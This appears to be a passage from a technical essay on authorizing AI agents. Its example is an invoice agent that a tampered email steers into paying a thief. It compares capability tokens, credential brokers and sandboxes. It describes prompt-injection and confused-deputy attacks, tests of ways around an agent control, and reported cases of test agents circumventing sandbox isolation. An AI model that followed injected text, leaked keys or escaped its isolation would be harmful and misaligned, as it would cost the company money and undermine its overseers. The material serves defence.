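The main drawback of macaroons is that only the issuing service can check them. Checking requires the root key, and anyone with that key could create a macaroon with any caveats. Birgisson and colleagues accepted this in return for speed, since on their server an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA public-key signature took 458. Speed is a weaker argument now, since AgentCap's entire issuing step, including a public-key signature, took a median of 66.9 microseconds. *CAPMAS* uses a macaroon-style chain for agents, but names Biscuit as an alternative that uses public keys and still lets holders narrow tokens offline.

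The draft standard *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) requires every delegation to go through a server, rather than letting agents narrow tokens offline. The server checks that the new permissions are a strict subset of the old ones. Each delegation therefore takes an extra request, but the server has a record of every token and can revoke a whole chain at once. The invoice company would probably do better with such a server, because all its payments already have to pass through one gateway.

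### Stolen tokens and reused tokens

A macaroon is still a bearer token, so anyone who steals a copy can use it within its caveats. An agent that can leak an employee's address to an outside site can leak a token the same way.

The alternative is to tie the token to a key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues set out a standard way to do this in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The client, which is the program that will use the token, creates a public key and a matching private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With each request, the client sends a short proof signed with the private key. The proof contains the time, a unique identifier, the web address of the request, its HTTP method (such as GET or POST) and a hash of the token. A hash is a short string computed from data, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash. A thief who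 has only the token cannot produce the proof, and a server that records the identifiers can reject a reused proof.

This protects against theft but not against misuse by the client itself. Fett and colleagues say that an attacker who runs code inside the legitimate client can use the key to make valid proofs, and that there is "most likely no feasible defense" at that level other than keeping such code out. A steered agent poses much the same problem, because the application around the model will sign whatever requests the model makes. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, where a payment request would normally put the account number and amount.

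Expiry and single use limit the damage from theft and misuse. A thief who obtained a reusable token for payments of up to 5,000 euros and made one payment a minute could take 300,000 euros in an hour. A single-use token would limit the loss to 5,000 euros, and under AgentCap's sample rule the thief would have 30 seconds to use it. Sweeney's draft limits tokens to an hour and recommends 15 minutes.

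Bad calls can still pass within these limits. In one of Suresh and Gao's tests, a comparison system that checked only expiry and the number of calls let eight calls through before reaching the call limit. A steered agent can also request a new token for each fraudulent payment, so the decision to issue a token matters more than the token's lifetime.

### Binding a token to an exact action

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) closes the gap that AgentCap's fields leave between checking the arguments and using the token. Chen's system treats each action like an insurance risk, estimating the possible loss and setting aside part of a fixed budget to cover it. If the budget is large enough, the system issues a token containing a hash of the action, a hash of the information the decision depended on, the policy version and an expiry time.

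Before carrying out the action, the executor recomputes the hashes and compares them with the token. If anything differs, the token becomes void. The system must then reassess the action or fall back on something safer, such as drafting a large payment for a person to approve.

The hash of the action prevents anyone from changing the account number after approval. The hash of the information protects against changes in circumstances. Suppose the policy engine approves a payment to supplier A at 9:00, and the payment waits in a queue. At 9:05 the accountant learns that someone has broken into A's mailbox, and marks A's record as frozen. When the executor reaches the payment at 9:10, the action is unchanged, but the hash of A's record no longer matches, so the executor refuses to pay. Security engineers would call paying on the outdated approval a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

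Hashing requires a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing each action. A program could write an amount as "4200" or "4,200.00" and put the fields in any order, and each version would have a different hash. Chen's system sorts tables and columns, rounds numbers to six decimal places and converts times to one time zone. A mistake in the canonical form can cause needless refusals or, worse, let a token cover the wrong action. If the form left out the currency, for example, a token for 4,200 Danish kroner would also cover a payment of 4,200 euros.

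The designer also has to choose what the hash covers. If it covered the whole inbox, every new email would void every waiting payment, so Chen includes only the data that the decision used. Leaving something out can be dangerous too. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes a service that confirmed a document was still the right version, then delivered it even though the owner's policy had changed and no longer allowed it.

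The remedy proposed there is to check the permission at the moment the effect becomes final. If one service controls the approval and another controls the resource, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use reservation for the exact effect, and the resource service uses it up in the same step as the change. In a test with LangChain, a popular set of libraries for building agents, this method refused 28 changes across 23 runs. LangChain alone made the same changes without authority. The permission changed after the model's last turn, so even a careful model could not have noticed.

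An outside bank is unlikely to accept the company's reservations. The executor can run its checks immediately before sending the payment and lock A's record until the bank replies, but it cannot recall the payment if the accountant freezes the record a second too late.

Chen does not claim to protect against someone who steals the underlying credentials, takes over the executor or creates tokens outside the system. The hashes also don't show whether the original decision was right.

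### A token for supplier A's invoice

With a separate capability for each supplier, the company could leave the account number out of proposals altogether. Suppose, however, that its payment software requires one. The agent reads A's genuine invoice for 4,200 euros and proposes a payment. The policy engine compares the account number with the supplier records, confirms that the invoice is unpaid, and issues this token:

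| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Token identifier | T-1 |
| Holder | Invoice agent, session 12 |
| Action and resource | Pay from the company's main account |
| Hash of the action | Computed from: supplier A, A's recorded account, 4,200.00 euros, invoice 317 |
| Hash of the information used | Computed from: A's supplier record, and invoice 317 as unpaid |
| Policy version | 8 |
| Uses | 1 |
| Expiry | 30 seconds after issue |
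| Signature | The policy engine's, over all the fields above |

The agent first submits the genuine proposal with T-1. The executor verifies the signature, the holder, the policy version and the expiry, then computes both hashes from the proposal and the current records. Everything matches and T-1 has one use left, so the executor marks the token as used, sends the payment with the broker's credential and records the invoice as paid.

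Suppose the agent had read the tampered email before using T-1 and submitted the token with the thief's account number. The signature is genuine, the token is unused, and the action, resource and amount are as expected. A gateway that compared only the action and resource would let the payment through. The executor rejects it because the changed account number gives the action a different hash.

The agent could instead request a new token for the tampered payment. The policy engine would reject the request because the thief's account does not match the one in A's record. If the engine skipped that comparison, it would issue a valid token for the theft, and the payment would pass the hash check because the hash would cover the thief's account number.

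The last proposal is a replay. Five seconds after the genuine payment, the agent submits the same proposal with T-1 again. The signature and the hash of the action still match, and the token has not expired, but the executor refuses because T-1 has no uses left. The hash of the information used would also fail to match, since the invoice is no longer unpaid. If the agent requests a new token for the same invoice, the limit on uses doesn't prevent a second payment, so the policy engine has to detect that the company has already paid.

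If two copies of the proposal arrive at almost the same moment, the executor might check the number of uses for both before it marks the token as used for either, and so pay twice. It therefore has to check and mark the token in a single step that nothing can interrupt. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* makes this a separate stage before the action, in which the system uses up the capability to obtain a temporary right to execute.

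Using up the token first creates a smaller problem. If the connection to the bank fails halfway through, the executor may not get confirmation of whether the bank has paid, and it can't use T-1 again to find out. Payment services often solve this with an idempotency key, a unique label for a request. The executor can resend the request with the same key, and the bank will recognise the repeat and not pay twice.

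### What agent frameworks check by default

A company can check every call without tokens if one program makes the decision and carries it out immediately. Many developers don't have even this per-call check. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of three widely used products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payments company Stripe's toolkit for agents. Mellafe Zuvic looked for per-call authorization, a decision on one concrete action with its actual arguments, and found none in the default settings of any product.

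All three have a tool menu, a list of the tools that an agent may call. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", but a tool menu is not a capability in the security sense. It might list a payment tool, but it doesn't identify a grant that covers a particular payment.

LangChain finds the tool by the name the model gives, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but these aren't guaranteed to be able to stop it. They can also add human approval, which is off by default. LlamaIndex works similarly. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and doesn't record a security event.

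Stripe's toolkit also limits the agent with a fixed list of allowed actions and API keys with restricted permissions. Within those limits, it passes on the amount, currency and customer the model supplies. Mellafe Zuvic could not examine Stripe's own servers, which may make other checks, and does not claim to have found a vulnerability in any of the products. The audit shows that developers have to add per-call authorization themselves.

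How much this matters depends on how often a model attempts a harmful action. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models, in which the attacker presented the harmful action as part of the user's task. Fifteen flagship models attempted the action in 18.9 per cent of cases on average, and 12 cheaper models in 60.3 per cent. The test counted attempts in a simulated setting, not completed attacks, and the averages are reported without confidence intervals. Still, a company that processes thousands of invoices has a good reason to choose a cheap model, and would then rely more heavily on later checks.

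### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also built a control called ScopeGate, which makes five checks on each call:

1. Scope: the policy has to list the tool.
2. Authorization: restricted arguments, such as a payee's account, have to be on a list of approved values.
3. Money: the amount has to be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. Idempotency: an action that needs an idempotency key has to have one, and the key has to come from trusted software.
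5. Default deny: ScopeGate refuses any call that has not passed every other check, and treats an error as a refusal.

No language model takes part in these decisions. A model must not draft or change the policy either, because an attacker who could steer that model could add an account to the approved list.

One demonstration used a fixed tool call in place of a steered model's output. The call was written to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate refused the same call because the attacker's account was not on the approved list.

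Mellafe Zuvic then tried 48 prepared ways of getting past ScopeGate, including look-alike characters, invisible spaces, misspelt tool names and values of the wrong type. None of them worked. In a second test, another model, GLM-5.2, acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason for each refusal. The attacker made 29 unauthorized attempts, all of which failed. Nine other rounds produced malformed calls, and two produced legitimate ones, which ScopeGate allowed. It also allowed all ten calls in a separate test of legitimate use.

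The prepared tests exposed a fault in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which refused an amount if it was greater than the ceiling. That version accepted NaN ("not a number"), a special numeric value that results from calculations such as zero divided by zero, because any test of whether NaN is greater than another number returns false. The corrected version accepts an amount only if it is finite and within the range, so it refuses NaN. A signature or a hash would not have caught the fault, because the rule itself was wrong.

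All these results come from one author's tests of the author's own control. Mellafe Zuvic says they apply only to the methods and the attacker in the tests, and lists longer attacks and attempts by outsiders as future work. The evidence on legitimate calls is especially limited, because a control that wrongly refused a quarter of them would still have about a 6 per cent chance of allowing ten in a row.

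ScopeGate's rules are also less strict than a token that authorises one exact payment. It checks each argument separately, without access to the invoice, so it would allow an inflated payment below the ceiling or a payment to the wrong approved supplier. Its fourth check requires an idempotency key but does not record which keys the agent has already used, so it relies on the payment service to detect replays.

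## How can an agent use a service without holding its key?

After a proposal passes the token checks, the executor still has to present a key to the bank. If the agent can read that key, it can skip the checks and call the bank directly.

Many agents can read their keys. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that many frameworks guide developers to store API keys in unencrypted environment variables. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company's hosted agents at first ran the code they wrote in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the credentials, so an injected instruction could obtain them just by persuading the model to read its own environment. Anthropic considered relying on tokens with narrower permissions, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly intelligent model could not do with them, so it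 moved the tokens out of the model's reach.

With credential injection, a broker outside the agent's environment adds the key to each outgoing request, so the agent can use the service without having access to the key.

### A request with a placeholder

Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* describes how the company's own broker handles a request. For the invoice agent, the steps would be:

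1. The agent writes an ordinary web request to the bank, with a meaningless placeholder where the key belongs.
2. The agent's environment sends the request to the broker instead of the bank.
3. The broker identifies the agent and looks for a rule that covers the bank's address.
4. If it finds one, it replaces the placeholder with the real key.
5. The broker forwards the request, which looks to the bank like any other authenticated request.
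6. The bank's reply returns to the agent through the broker.

The third step keeps the key from going to the wrong place. If the agent sends the same request to a thief's server, no rule covers that address, and the thief gets at most a placeholder. The broker must not rely on the model for the address. *Agent Authenticator* proposes that trusted software read it from the live connection, so that the model cannot send the bank's key to another server by giving the bank's address.

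Web requests normally travel encrypted, so the broker has to decrypt each one to find the placeholder. NVIDIA's *Providers*, the credential documentation for its OpenShell software, warns that without decryption the placeholder reaches the service unchanged. The request then fails, but the key is not exposed.

Placeholders also fail when a program needs the key for a calculation. Amazon's cloud services, for example, require a signature computed from the key, so one computed from a placeholder is invalid. OpenAI advises developers to keep such a key in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the whole operation.

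### Forwarding proxies and typed executors

A forwarding proxy checks where a request is going and leaves the rest to the agent. This can give the agent a lot of freedom, because a bank might use one web address for payments, statements and account settings. A typed executor accepts only particular kinds of request, fixing the HTTP method, the path within the site and the format of the body.

| What the agent requests | Forwarding proxy | Typed executor for payments |
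|---|---|---|
| Send the key to a thief's server | Withholds the key | Refuses |
| Download the company's bank statements | Adds the key and forwards | Refuses |
| Add a new user to the bank account | Adds the key and forwards | Refuses |
| Pay 4,200 euros to a thief's account | Adds the key and forwards | Pays, unless it also checks the account number |

A typed executor takes more work because someone has to define each permitted operation. A forwarding proxy appeals largely because it works with existing programs. Infisical argues that a broker should let agents keep the tools they already use.

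### How CapSeal works

Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype broker with typed executors for web requests and for SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines. It handles a request in six stages:

1. Registration: the agent opens a session, and the broker gets the identity of the calling process from the operating system instead of accepting the agent's own claim.
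2. Capability request: the agent states its intent, the secret it wants the broker to use and the limits it will accept, such as one host and path.
3. Policy evaluation: the broker grants the capability, refuses it or requires further approval.
4. Invocation: the agent submits a handle for the capability with the content of the request. It adds a sequence number, a one-time value and a timestamp, which let the broker reject replays.
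5. Mediated execution: the broker checks the request against the session and the capability, adds the secret and performs the action.
6. Audit export: the broker produces cryptographic evidence of the action for a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

For a web request, the broker first compares the method, host and path with the capability. It then enforces a size limit and a list of permitted headers (labelled lines that accompany a request), and rejects any authorization header the agent supplied. Finally, it checks the body against a schema. If a request fails any of these checks, the broker does not send the secret over the network. CapSeal also removes credentials from replies.

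SSH needs a different approach, because a user logs in by signing a message with a private key. People often keep the key on their own computer and let programs in other environments connect to a signing service there. Those programs cannot copy the key, but they can request signatures for logins that nobody intended. Jin and colleagues consider this a form of ambient authority that is hard to limit, so CapSeal's broker logs in and runs the command for the agent.

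The capability for an SSH command fixes the remote machine, the user account and the opening words of the command. It also limits the number of arguments and the size of the output, to three arguments and 2,048 bytes in one example. The broker compares the remote machine's own key with a copy in the capability, so an impostor with the right name fails the check. However, tools built around a forwarded signing service need changes before they will work with CapSeal.

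### What the CapSeal test found

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent its secrets directly. For each protocol, they used fixed prompts to try to make the agent reveal a key, use a key outside its permitted scope, or complete a legitimate task.

| Share of trials | First baseline | Second baseline | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
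| SSH key leaked | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized use, HTTP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized use, SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate task completed, both protocols | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The only difference is in HTTP key leakage, which fell from every trial to none. That supports the claim that an agent cannot reveal a key it never receives. The test gives no evidence that CapSeal prevents misuse, because no unauthorized use succeeded against the baselines either. CapSeal's limits on hosts, paths and commands may well work, but showing that requires attacks that succeed without them.

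The broker added little delay. The median time rose from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds for a web request and from 7.470 to 7.678 milliseconds for an SSH command. Each figure comes from 500 trials against local servers, and the SSH trials excluded connection setup. A broker on another machine would add network delay to every call, so Infisical recommends placing it close to the agent.

### Which keys stay outside in current products

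Several companies now offer credential injection with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. The table draws on Docker's *Manage credentials*, NVIDIA's *Providers* and Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*.

| Product | Kept outside the sandbox | Inside the sandbox, or usable from it |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | API keys for declared services, passwords for software registries, SSH private keys and, by default, OAuth tokens | OAuth tokens if a developer turns on "passthrough"; keys that someone sets by hand; a signing service for the user's SSH keys |
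| NVIDIA OpenShell | API keys and tokens registered with OpenShell | Placeholders, according to the technical documentation |
| Anthropic's managed agents | Tokens for tool servers; secrets registered as environment variables | Placeholders; any new token that the agent obtains by using a stored secret |

For SSH, Docker uses the arrangement that Jin and colleagues rejected. The private keys stay on the user's computer, but programs in the sandbox can request signatures made with them. Docker forwards these requests by default, although kits (add-on packages for its sandboxes) in the newest format have to ask for forwarding.

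NVIDIA's pages differ on what an OpenShell agent receives. *Providers* states that the agent's process never sees real credentials, and *Providers v2* also describes placeholders. But *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* (March 2026) states that the agent receives "the credentials as environment variables" and that agent code never handles the real keys. Both statements can be true only if the variables contain placeholders, which the page does not mention.

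NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* (June 2026) describes injecting credentials into the sandbox when it starts. Its closing claim that agents never see real keys covers only "managed inference traffic", requests to AI models through NVIDIA's router. The router removes any key the sandbox supplies and adds the real one outside the sandbox. The technical documentation is more specific and probably more reliable, but a company could check whether its own installation exposes keys to agents by setting up a sandbox with a test key and inspecting the variables inside.

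Anthropic's account of tokens for Git, a system for managing code, is also unclear. *Scaling Managed Agents* says the company uses a repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox, then wires the token "into the local git remote", the setting that records where to send changes. The agent never handles the token, but the wording doesn't make clear whether code in the sandbox could read it. *Managed Agents*, which appears to be a republished copy of an Anthropic reference file, says more definitely that the token never enters the container and that a proxy adds it after a request has left.

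OpenAI's hosted agents also use placeholders, and *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes their use by agents on Google's Gemini API. But OpenAI does not supply these secrets to environments that customers host themselves, and Anthropic tells customers who want the same protection there to run their own proxy.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their own company, Corvic. A program inside the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub but found no key in its environment variables, the file locations it searched or its own request headers. It also sent requests to three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive, and none returned a key. All 16 checks passed, but the test was small and not independent.

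### Theft and misuse

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists token theft and the confused deputy as separate threats. In token theft, an attacker copies a credential and uses it elsewhere. In a confused deputy attack, the credential stays where it is, and the attacker misuses it by steering the agent that is allowed to use it.

*Agent Authenticator* describes two incidents from 2025, one of key theft and one of misuse of an agent's access. In the first, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The theft would have failed if the machines had contained no readable keys. In the second, text in a public GitHub project led an agent to read private projects and publish their contents. The attacker didn't need a copy of the key because the agent already had access to both the private projects and the public one.

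If the invoice agent holds the bank's key and reads the tampered email, the attacker could make it send the key to an outside server. The attacker could then use the key from another computer a week later. Shutting down the agent would not stop this, so the company would have to cancel the key.

With a broker, the attacker has no key to copy and can act only through the agent while it is running. But the attacker can still get the agent to request a payment of 4,200 euros to the attacker's account. A forwarding proxy would add the key because the request is going to the right bank. A typed executor would also make the payment unless it checked the account number against the company's records. *Agent Authenticator* acknowledges that an attacker can misuse any service the agent has permission to use.

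In a security design for healthcare, *Caging the Agents* (2026) states that an attacker who takes over the agent gains access to the proxy's interface but not to the raw credentials. The amount of protection depends on which requests the proxy will carry out. The proxy in this design also limits the rate, destination and size of requests, which would slow an attacker trying to copy a whole database but would not stop a single bad payment.

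Kenney and colleagues scored several risks out of 25 before and after adding their broker. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the team's own judgments, but the smaller drop makes sense because a broker does not limit what the service lets the key do.

Removing the key from the broker may not be enough to stop misuse. OpenAI warns that deleting a stored credential neither revokes it with the service nor stops a running session. If the accountant discovers the tampered email while the agent is working, the company should also end the session.

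### What the broker must get right

A service's reply can reveal the key, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. For one type of secret, Docker's proxy masks the value it inserted if it finds it in the reply, including in several common encodings. Docker cautions that this can miss some cases, such as a key split across separate fields. NVIDIA's *Providers* states that OpenShell's proxy does not modify replies, so an echoed key would reach the agent. Anthropic replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so if the agent exchanges a stored secret for a session token, it can read that token. Anthropic advises developers to make the exchange themselves and store the session token in the vault.

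Where a broker inserts the key also affects who might see it. By default, Anthropic's system replaces the placeholder in both the headers and the body of a request. The body often includes text the agent has been working on, so the placeholder could end up in the reference line of a bank payment. The broker would then replace it with the real key, which the payee might see on a statement. Replacing the placeholder only in headers, which Anthropic describes as the narrower setting, is enough for most services. According to *Providers*, NVIDIA leaves request bodies unchanged, but NVIDIA's *credential storage* describes an optional setting that inserts a search service's key in the body.

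Redirects can also expose the key. A service can answer a request by sending the client to a different address, and a broker that follows with the key attached gives the key to whoever runs that address. Kenney and colleagues recommend preventing this but did not test their own broker for it. Docker faces a similar problem with private software registries, some of which require users to log in at a separate address. Its proxy sends the password to such an address only if the connection is encrypted and both the host and the path exactly match what the user has approved.

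The broker is an attractive target because it holds many keys. In 2024, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorized access to secrets stored on its platform and advised users to replace them, as Kenney and colleagues recount. CapSeal does not protect against an attacker with full administrative control of the machine, who could read the keys from the broker's memory. Infisical recommends running the broker on a separate machine, because containers on the same machine share the core of the operating system, and one flaw there could expose everything. It also warns against putting a broker on the public internet, where strangers could use it to make authenticated requests.

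Ordinary bugs can be just as harmful. Bhinder (2026), in *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, warns that a faulty broker may leak a key, insert the wrong one or allow requests it should block. Bhinder used an AI model to extend Infisical's broker and had other AI agents review the code. Among other faults, they found that the broker didn't check one of its own access tokens at startup, so a bad token would have gone unnoticed until later. Docker's software can run a command on the user's computer to fetch a secret. Docker tells users to keep the files for that command out of folders the sandbox can write to, because the agent could otherwise rewrite a program that later runs outside the sandbox.

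Finally, the agent may bypass the broker. Infisical directs traffic to its broker with `HTTPS_PROXY`, a setting that specifies which proxy programs should use for web requests. Most programs follow it, but code written by a steered agent can ignore it. The bank would reject a direct request that carried only the placeholder, so bypassing the broker is more dangerous if the agent can get another key. The audit in *Caging the Agents* found credentials in start-up scripts, project folders and configuration files that every user of the machine could read.

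A direct connection also lets the agent send invoices or bank statements to anyone, which requires no key. The company therefore has to block every network route except the one through the broker. OpenAI keeps two lists, one of the hosts a sandbox may contact and one of the hosts that may receive a particular secret. In Anthropic's system, a developer can leave the second list unrestricted, and Anthropic notes that the sandbox's network policy is then the only limit on where the secret can go.

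## How does this compare with putting the agent in a sandbox?

A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, whereas a capability check limits what a particular request can do at a service the agent is allowed to use. Each prevents harm that the other would allow. The sandbox should block every network route except the one through the broker. The broker is of little use unless something also keeps the agent away from the broker's keys.

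### What a sandbox enforces

A program can do calculations in its own memory, but it has to ask the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. These requests are called system calls.

A system-call filter blocks some kinds of request. Linux's original filter, seccomp, allowed a program only to read, write and exit, which is too little for most software. *Capsicum* (Watson, Anderson and colleagues, 2010), which presents its own sandbox for the FreeBSD operating system, describes how Google's Chromium browser worked around this limit. A trusted part of the browser made the forbidden calls for the restricted part, which took more than 11,000 lines of code. Linux now has a more flexible filter, seccomp-bpf, which lecture notes from the University of Washington distinguish from the one in *Capsicum*.

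A container gives a group of programs separate files, processes and network connections, although they still share the host's kernel. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own operating system. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) explain the basic principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*: the hardware checks that every memory address a program uses is within a permitted range, which only a supervisor program can change. According to the Washington notes, virtual machines provide good isolation but make sharing hard. An invoice agent sealed in a virtual machine could do little damage, but it also couldn't receive emails or pay bills.

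An outbound allowlist lists the hosts a sandbox may connect to, and a firewall or proxy blocks connections to all others. A single entry can cover many hosts. In Docker's notation, for example, `**.example.com` matches names with any number of parts before `example.com`.

GitHub combines several of these methods. Its agent runs in a container on a virtual machine, and a private network connects the container to a firewall. Because the agent needs the machine's compilers and scripts, GitHub gives it a read-only view of the machine's file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. A bare container would expose fewer files, but GitHub would have to reinstall the tools inside it and let the agent contact more network addresses.

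### The tampered invoice in a sandbox

Suppose the invoice company puts its agent in a container and gives it the bank key. The agent can write to one working folder, and the firewall lets it connect to the mail server, the language model and the bank. After reading the tampered email, the agent asks the bank to pay 4,200 euros to the thief's account.

The kernel allows the connection because the agent may use the network, and the firewall allows the request because the bank's address is on its list. The bank accepts the key and pays the thief. No part of the sandbox has malfunctioned, because paying supplier A's genuine invoice involves the same kinds of system call and the same address. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating on protection mechanisms, especially ones that are logically impossible to defeat, can create false confidence in the whole system.

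A capability check would have more information to use. It receives a payment request with a payee and an amount, so it can refuse the request because the account number doesn't match A's record. GitHub's logs differ in the same way. The firewall records network activity and destinations, while the gateway to the agent's tools records each tool call.

A more elaborate firewall could decrypt the request and read the account number. To decide whether to allow the payment, it would also need a rule about payees and access to the supplier records, and it would then be doing the executor's job.

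An allowlist has the same weakness when the agent sends data. The company might allow a code-hosting site so that the agent can download software, but such sites also accept uploads, so the agent could publish the supplier records there. A broker may even supply the key for the upload. For example, Docker's proxy can add a user's GitHub key to requests to GitHub's main site and to Gist, a text-sharing service.

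The sandbox protects better against attacks that never produce a proposal. Invoices often arrive as PDF files, and the program that converts them to text may have a flaw that lets a malicious file take control of it. The attacker's code could then try to delete the company's files or copy them to an outside server. A capability check on payments would not cover these actions. The sandbox would confine the deletions to the working folder and block the connection to the unlisted server.

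### What a broker needs from a sandbox

Saltzer and Schroeder compare protection to a wall around an object, with a guard at the door. In the invoice company's system, the capability check is the guard, and it can't stop an agent that finds a gap in the wall. The principle of complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority.

This principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. If a script resends failed payments after a power cut, for instance, those payments need the same checks as any others. The system also needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder add that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Relying on a remembered result risks a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

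A broker can't keep keys secret from an agent that can read the broker's memory or files. GitHub's automation system normally treats everything running on a virtual machine as one trusted group. Every process can see the keys in environment variables and configuration files, so a broker that kept its keys there would not hide them from the agent. GitHub therefore keeps the keys for the agent's tools and the key for the language model in containers separate from the agent's.

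Docker's software normally stores keys in the operating system's password store. On Linux machines without one, it saves them in a file, usually in a subfolder of the user's home folder, and any process that can read the file can retrieve them. Sharing the whole home folder with a sandbox could therefore give the agent the keys that the proxy is supposed to withhold.

The agent may also have another route to the bank, such as an old password and a direct connection. Sending all traffic through a proxy may not prevent this. Docker's proxy overwrites the credential on encrypted requests that it manages, but forwards unencrypted requests with any credentials the program has supplied. The broker therefore has to be the only route to the bank and refuse any credentials the agent supplies.

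Sandboxes can fail too. In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration. Both companies also identified problems with their models' behaviour.

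In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It then searched recent internal evaluations for similar problems. In those run in its own sandbox software, it found no model that had broken through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. For a company with an ordinary invoice agent, a mistake in the settings is probably a more immediate concern than an unknown flaw in the sandbox software.

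Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep API keys outside the sandbox and to verify its isolation before every cybersecurity evaluation. It also recommends having the model try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. The invoice company could run a simpler test before its agent handles real invoices. It would try to reach a test version of the bank's service from inside the container without going through the broker.

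### Capsicum: a sandbox made of capabilities

Capsicum uses capabilities to build a sandbox, so a Unix program can run without its user's full authority. Jonathan Anderson (2017), in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, notes that people often need finer control, such as to share a single contact.

Under Capsicum, a program can start normally and open the files it needs. It then calls `cap_enter` to enter capability mode, where it can't open a file by its full path, choose a new network address to connect to, or look up another process by its number. The program can't leave capability mode, and any program it starts is also in that mode.

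The program has now given up its ambient authority. It keeps its file descriptors, the numbers that Unix programs use to refer to open files and connections, and other programs can pass it more. A Capsicum capability pairs a file descriptor with a list of permitted operations, chosen from about 60 possible operations. A program can attenuate a capability by removing operations from its list.

A capability for a folder gives access to the files inside it. Capsicum rejects any path containing "..", the symbol for the parent folder, even if the path would lead back inside. Watson and colleagues chose this strict rule because a looser check could fail if two sandboxed programs rearranged the folders while the kernel was following a path.

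The invoice company could use Capsicum for its PDF converter. A trusted program would open one invoice for reading and one text file for writing, pass the converter both file descriptors, and put it into capability mode. If a malicious PDF took control of the converter, the attacker's code couldn't open the supplier records or contact an outside server. But it could write a false account number into the text file. The agent might then propose a payment to that account, so the company would still need to check the payee.

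Capsicum also shows how a system can come close to complete mediation in practice. Watson and colleagues put the permission check in the FreeBSD kernel function that converts a descriptor's number into the file or connection it refers to. They also required any kernel code calling that function to state which permissions the operation needs, so the compiler would report an error if they had overlooked a call.

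These checks don't help if a program starts with descriptors it shouldn't have. Watson and colleagues needed only two new lines of code to put `tcpdump`, a tool for inspecting network traffic, into capability mode. It could still read what the user typed because it had kept an unrestricted descriptor for the terminal, so they restricted that too. They made a similar change to a program that obtains network settings, but it could still alter its database of settings and send arbitrary messages to the system log.

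Watson and colleagues used Chromium to compare the work that different sandboxes require. The Capsicum version took about 100 lines of code. The Windows version took 22,350, and it still let a sandboxed process connect to internet servers and didn't protect files on some USB sticks. The comparison favours Capsicum partly because Chromium's developers had already divided the browser into separate processes; otherwise, 100 lines would not have been enough. The comparison also dates from 2010, and lines of code measure programming effort better than security. Capsicum added little delay, about 2.4 milliseconds when starting the compression program `gzip` in a sandbox.

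Capsicum's permissions cover operations such as reading and writing, not payments. If the agent's process had a writable descriptor for a connection to the bank, it could send any payment request. The company should instead give it a descriptor for a connection to the broker. The kernel would then prevent the agent from opening its own connection to the bank, and the broker would check the payee and the amount.

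### Five failures compared

The table shows what each control does when a company uses it alone and configures it correctly. The ACL lists what the agent's account may do, the sandbox has an outbound allowlist, and the capability token fixes the payee and amount of a payment. The withheld credential is behind a forwarding proxy that checks only the destination.

| Failure | ACL | Sandbox | Capability token | Withheld credential |
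|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | Doesn't stop a thief whose key identifies them as the agent | Blocks sending the key to unlisted addresses, but not to permitted ones | Limits a stolen token to one payment, but doesn't protect a separate bank key | Prevents the theft, unless a reply reveals the key |
| Wrong payee | Allows it if the agent may make payments | Allows it because the bank's address is permitted | Stops it if the supplier records are correct | Allows it and adds the key |
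| Data sent to a permitted address | Limits which data the agent can read, but not where it sends them | Allows it | Stops it only if sending also requires a token that excludes the data or the recipient | Allows it, and may add a key |
| Local file damage | Protects files that the agent's account can't change | Protects files outside the folders the agent can write to | Doesn't stop it unless file changes also require tokens | Doesn't stop it |
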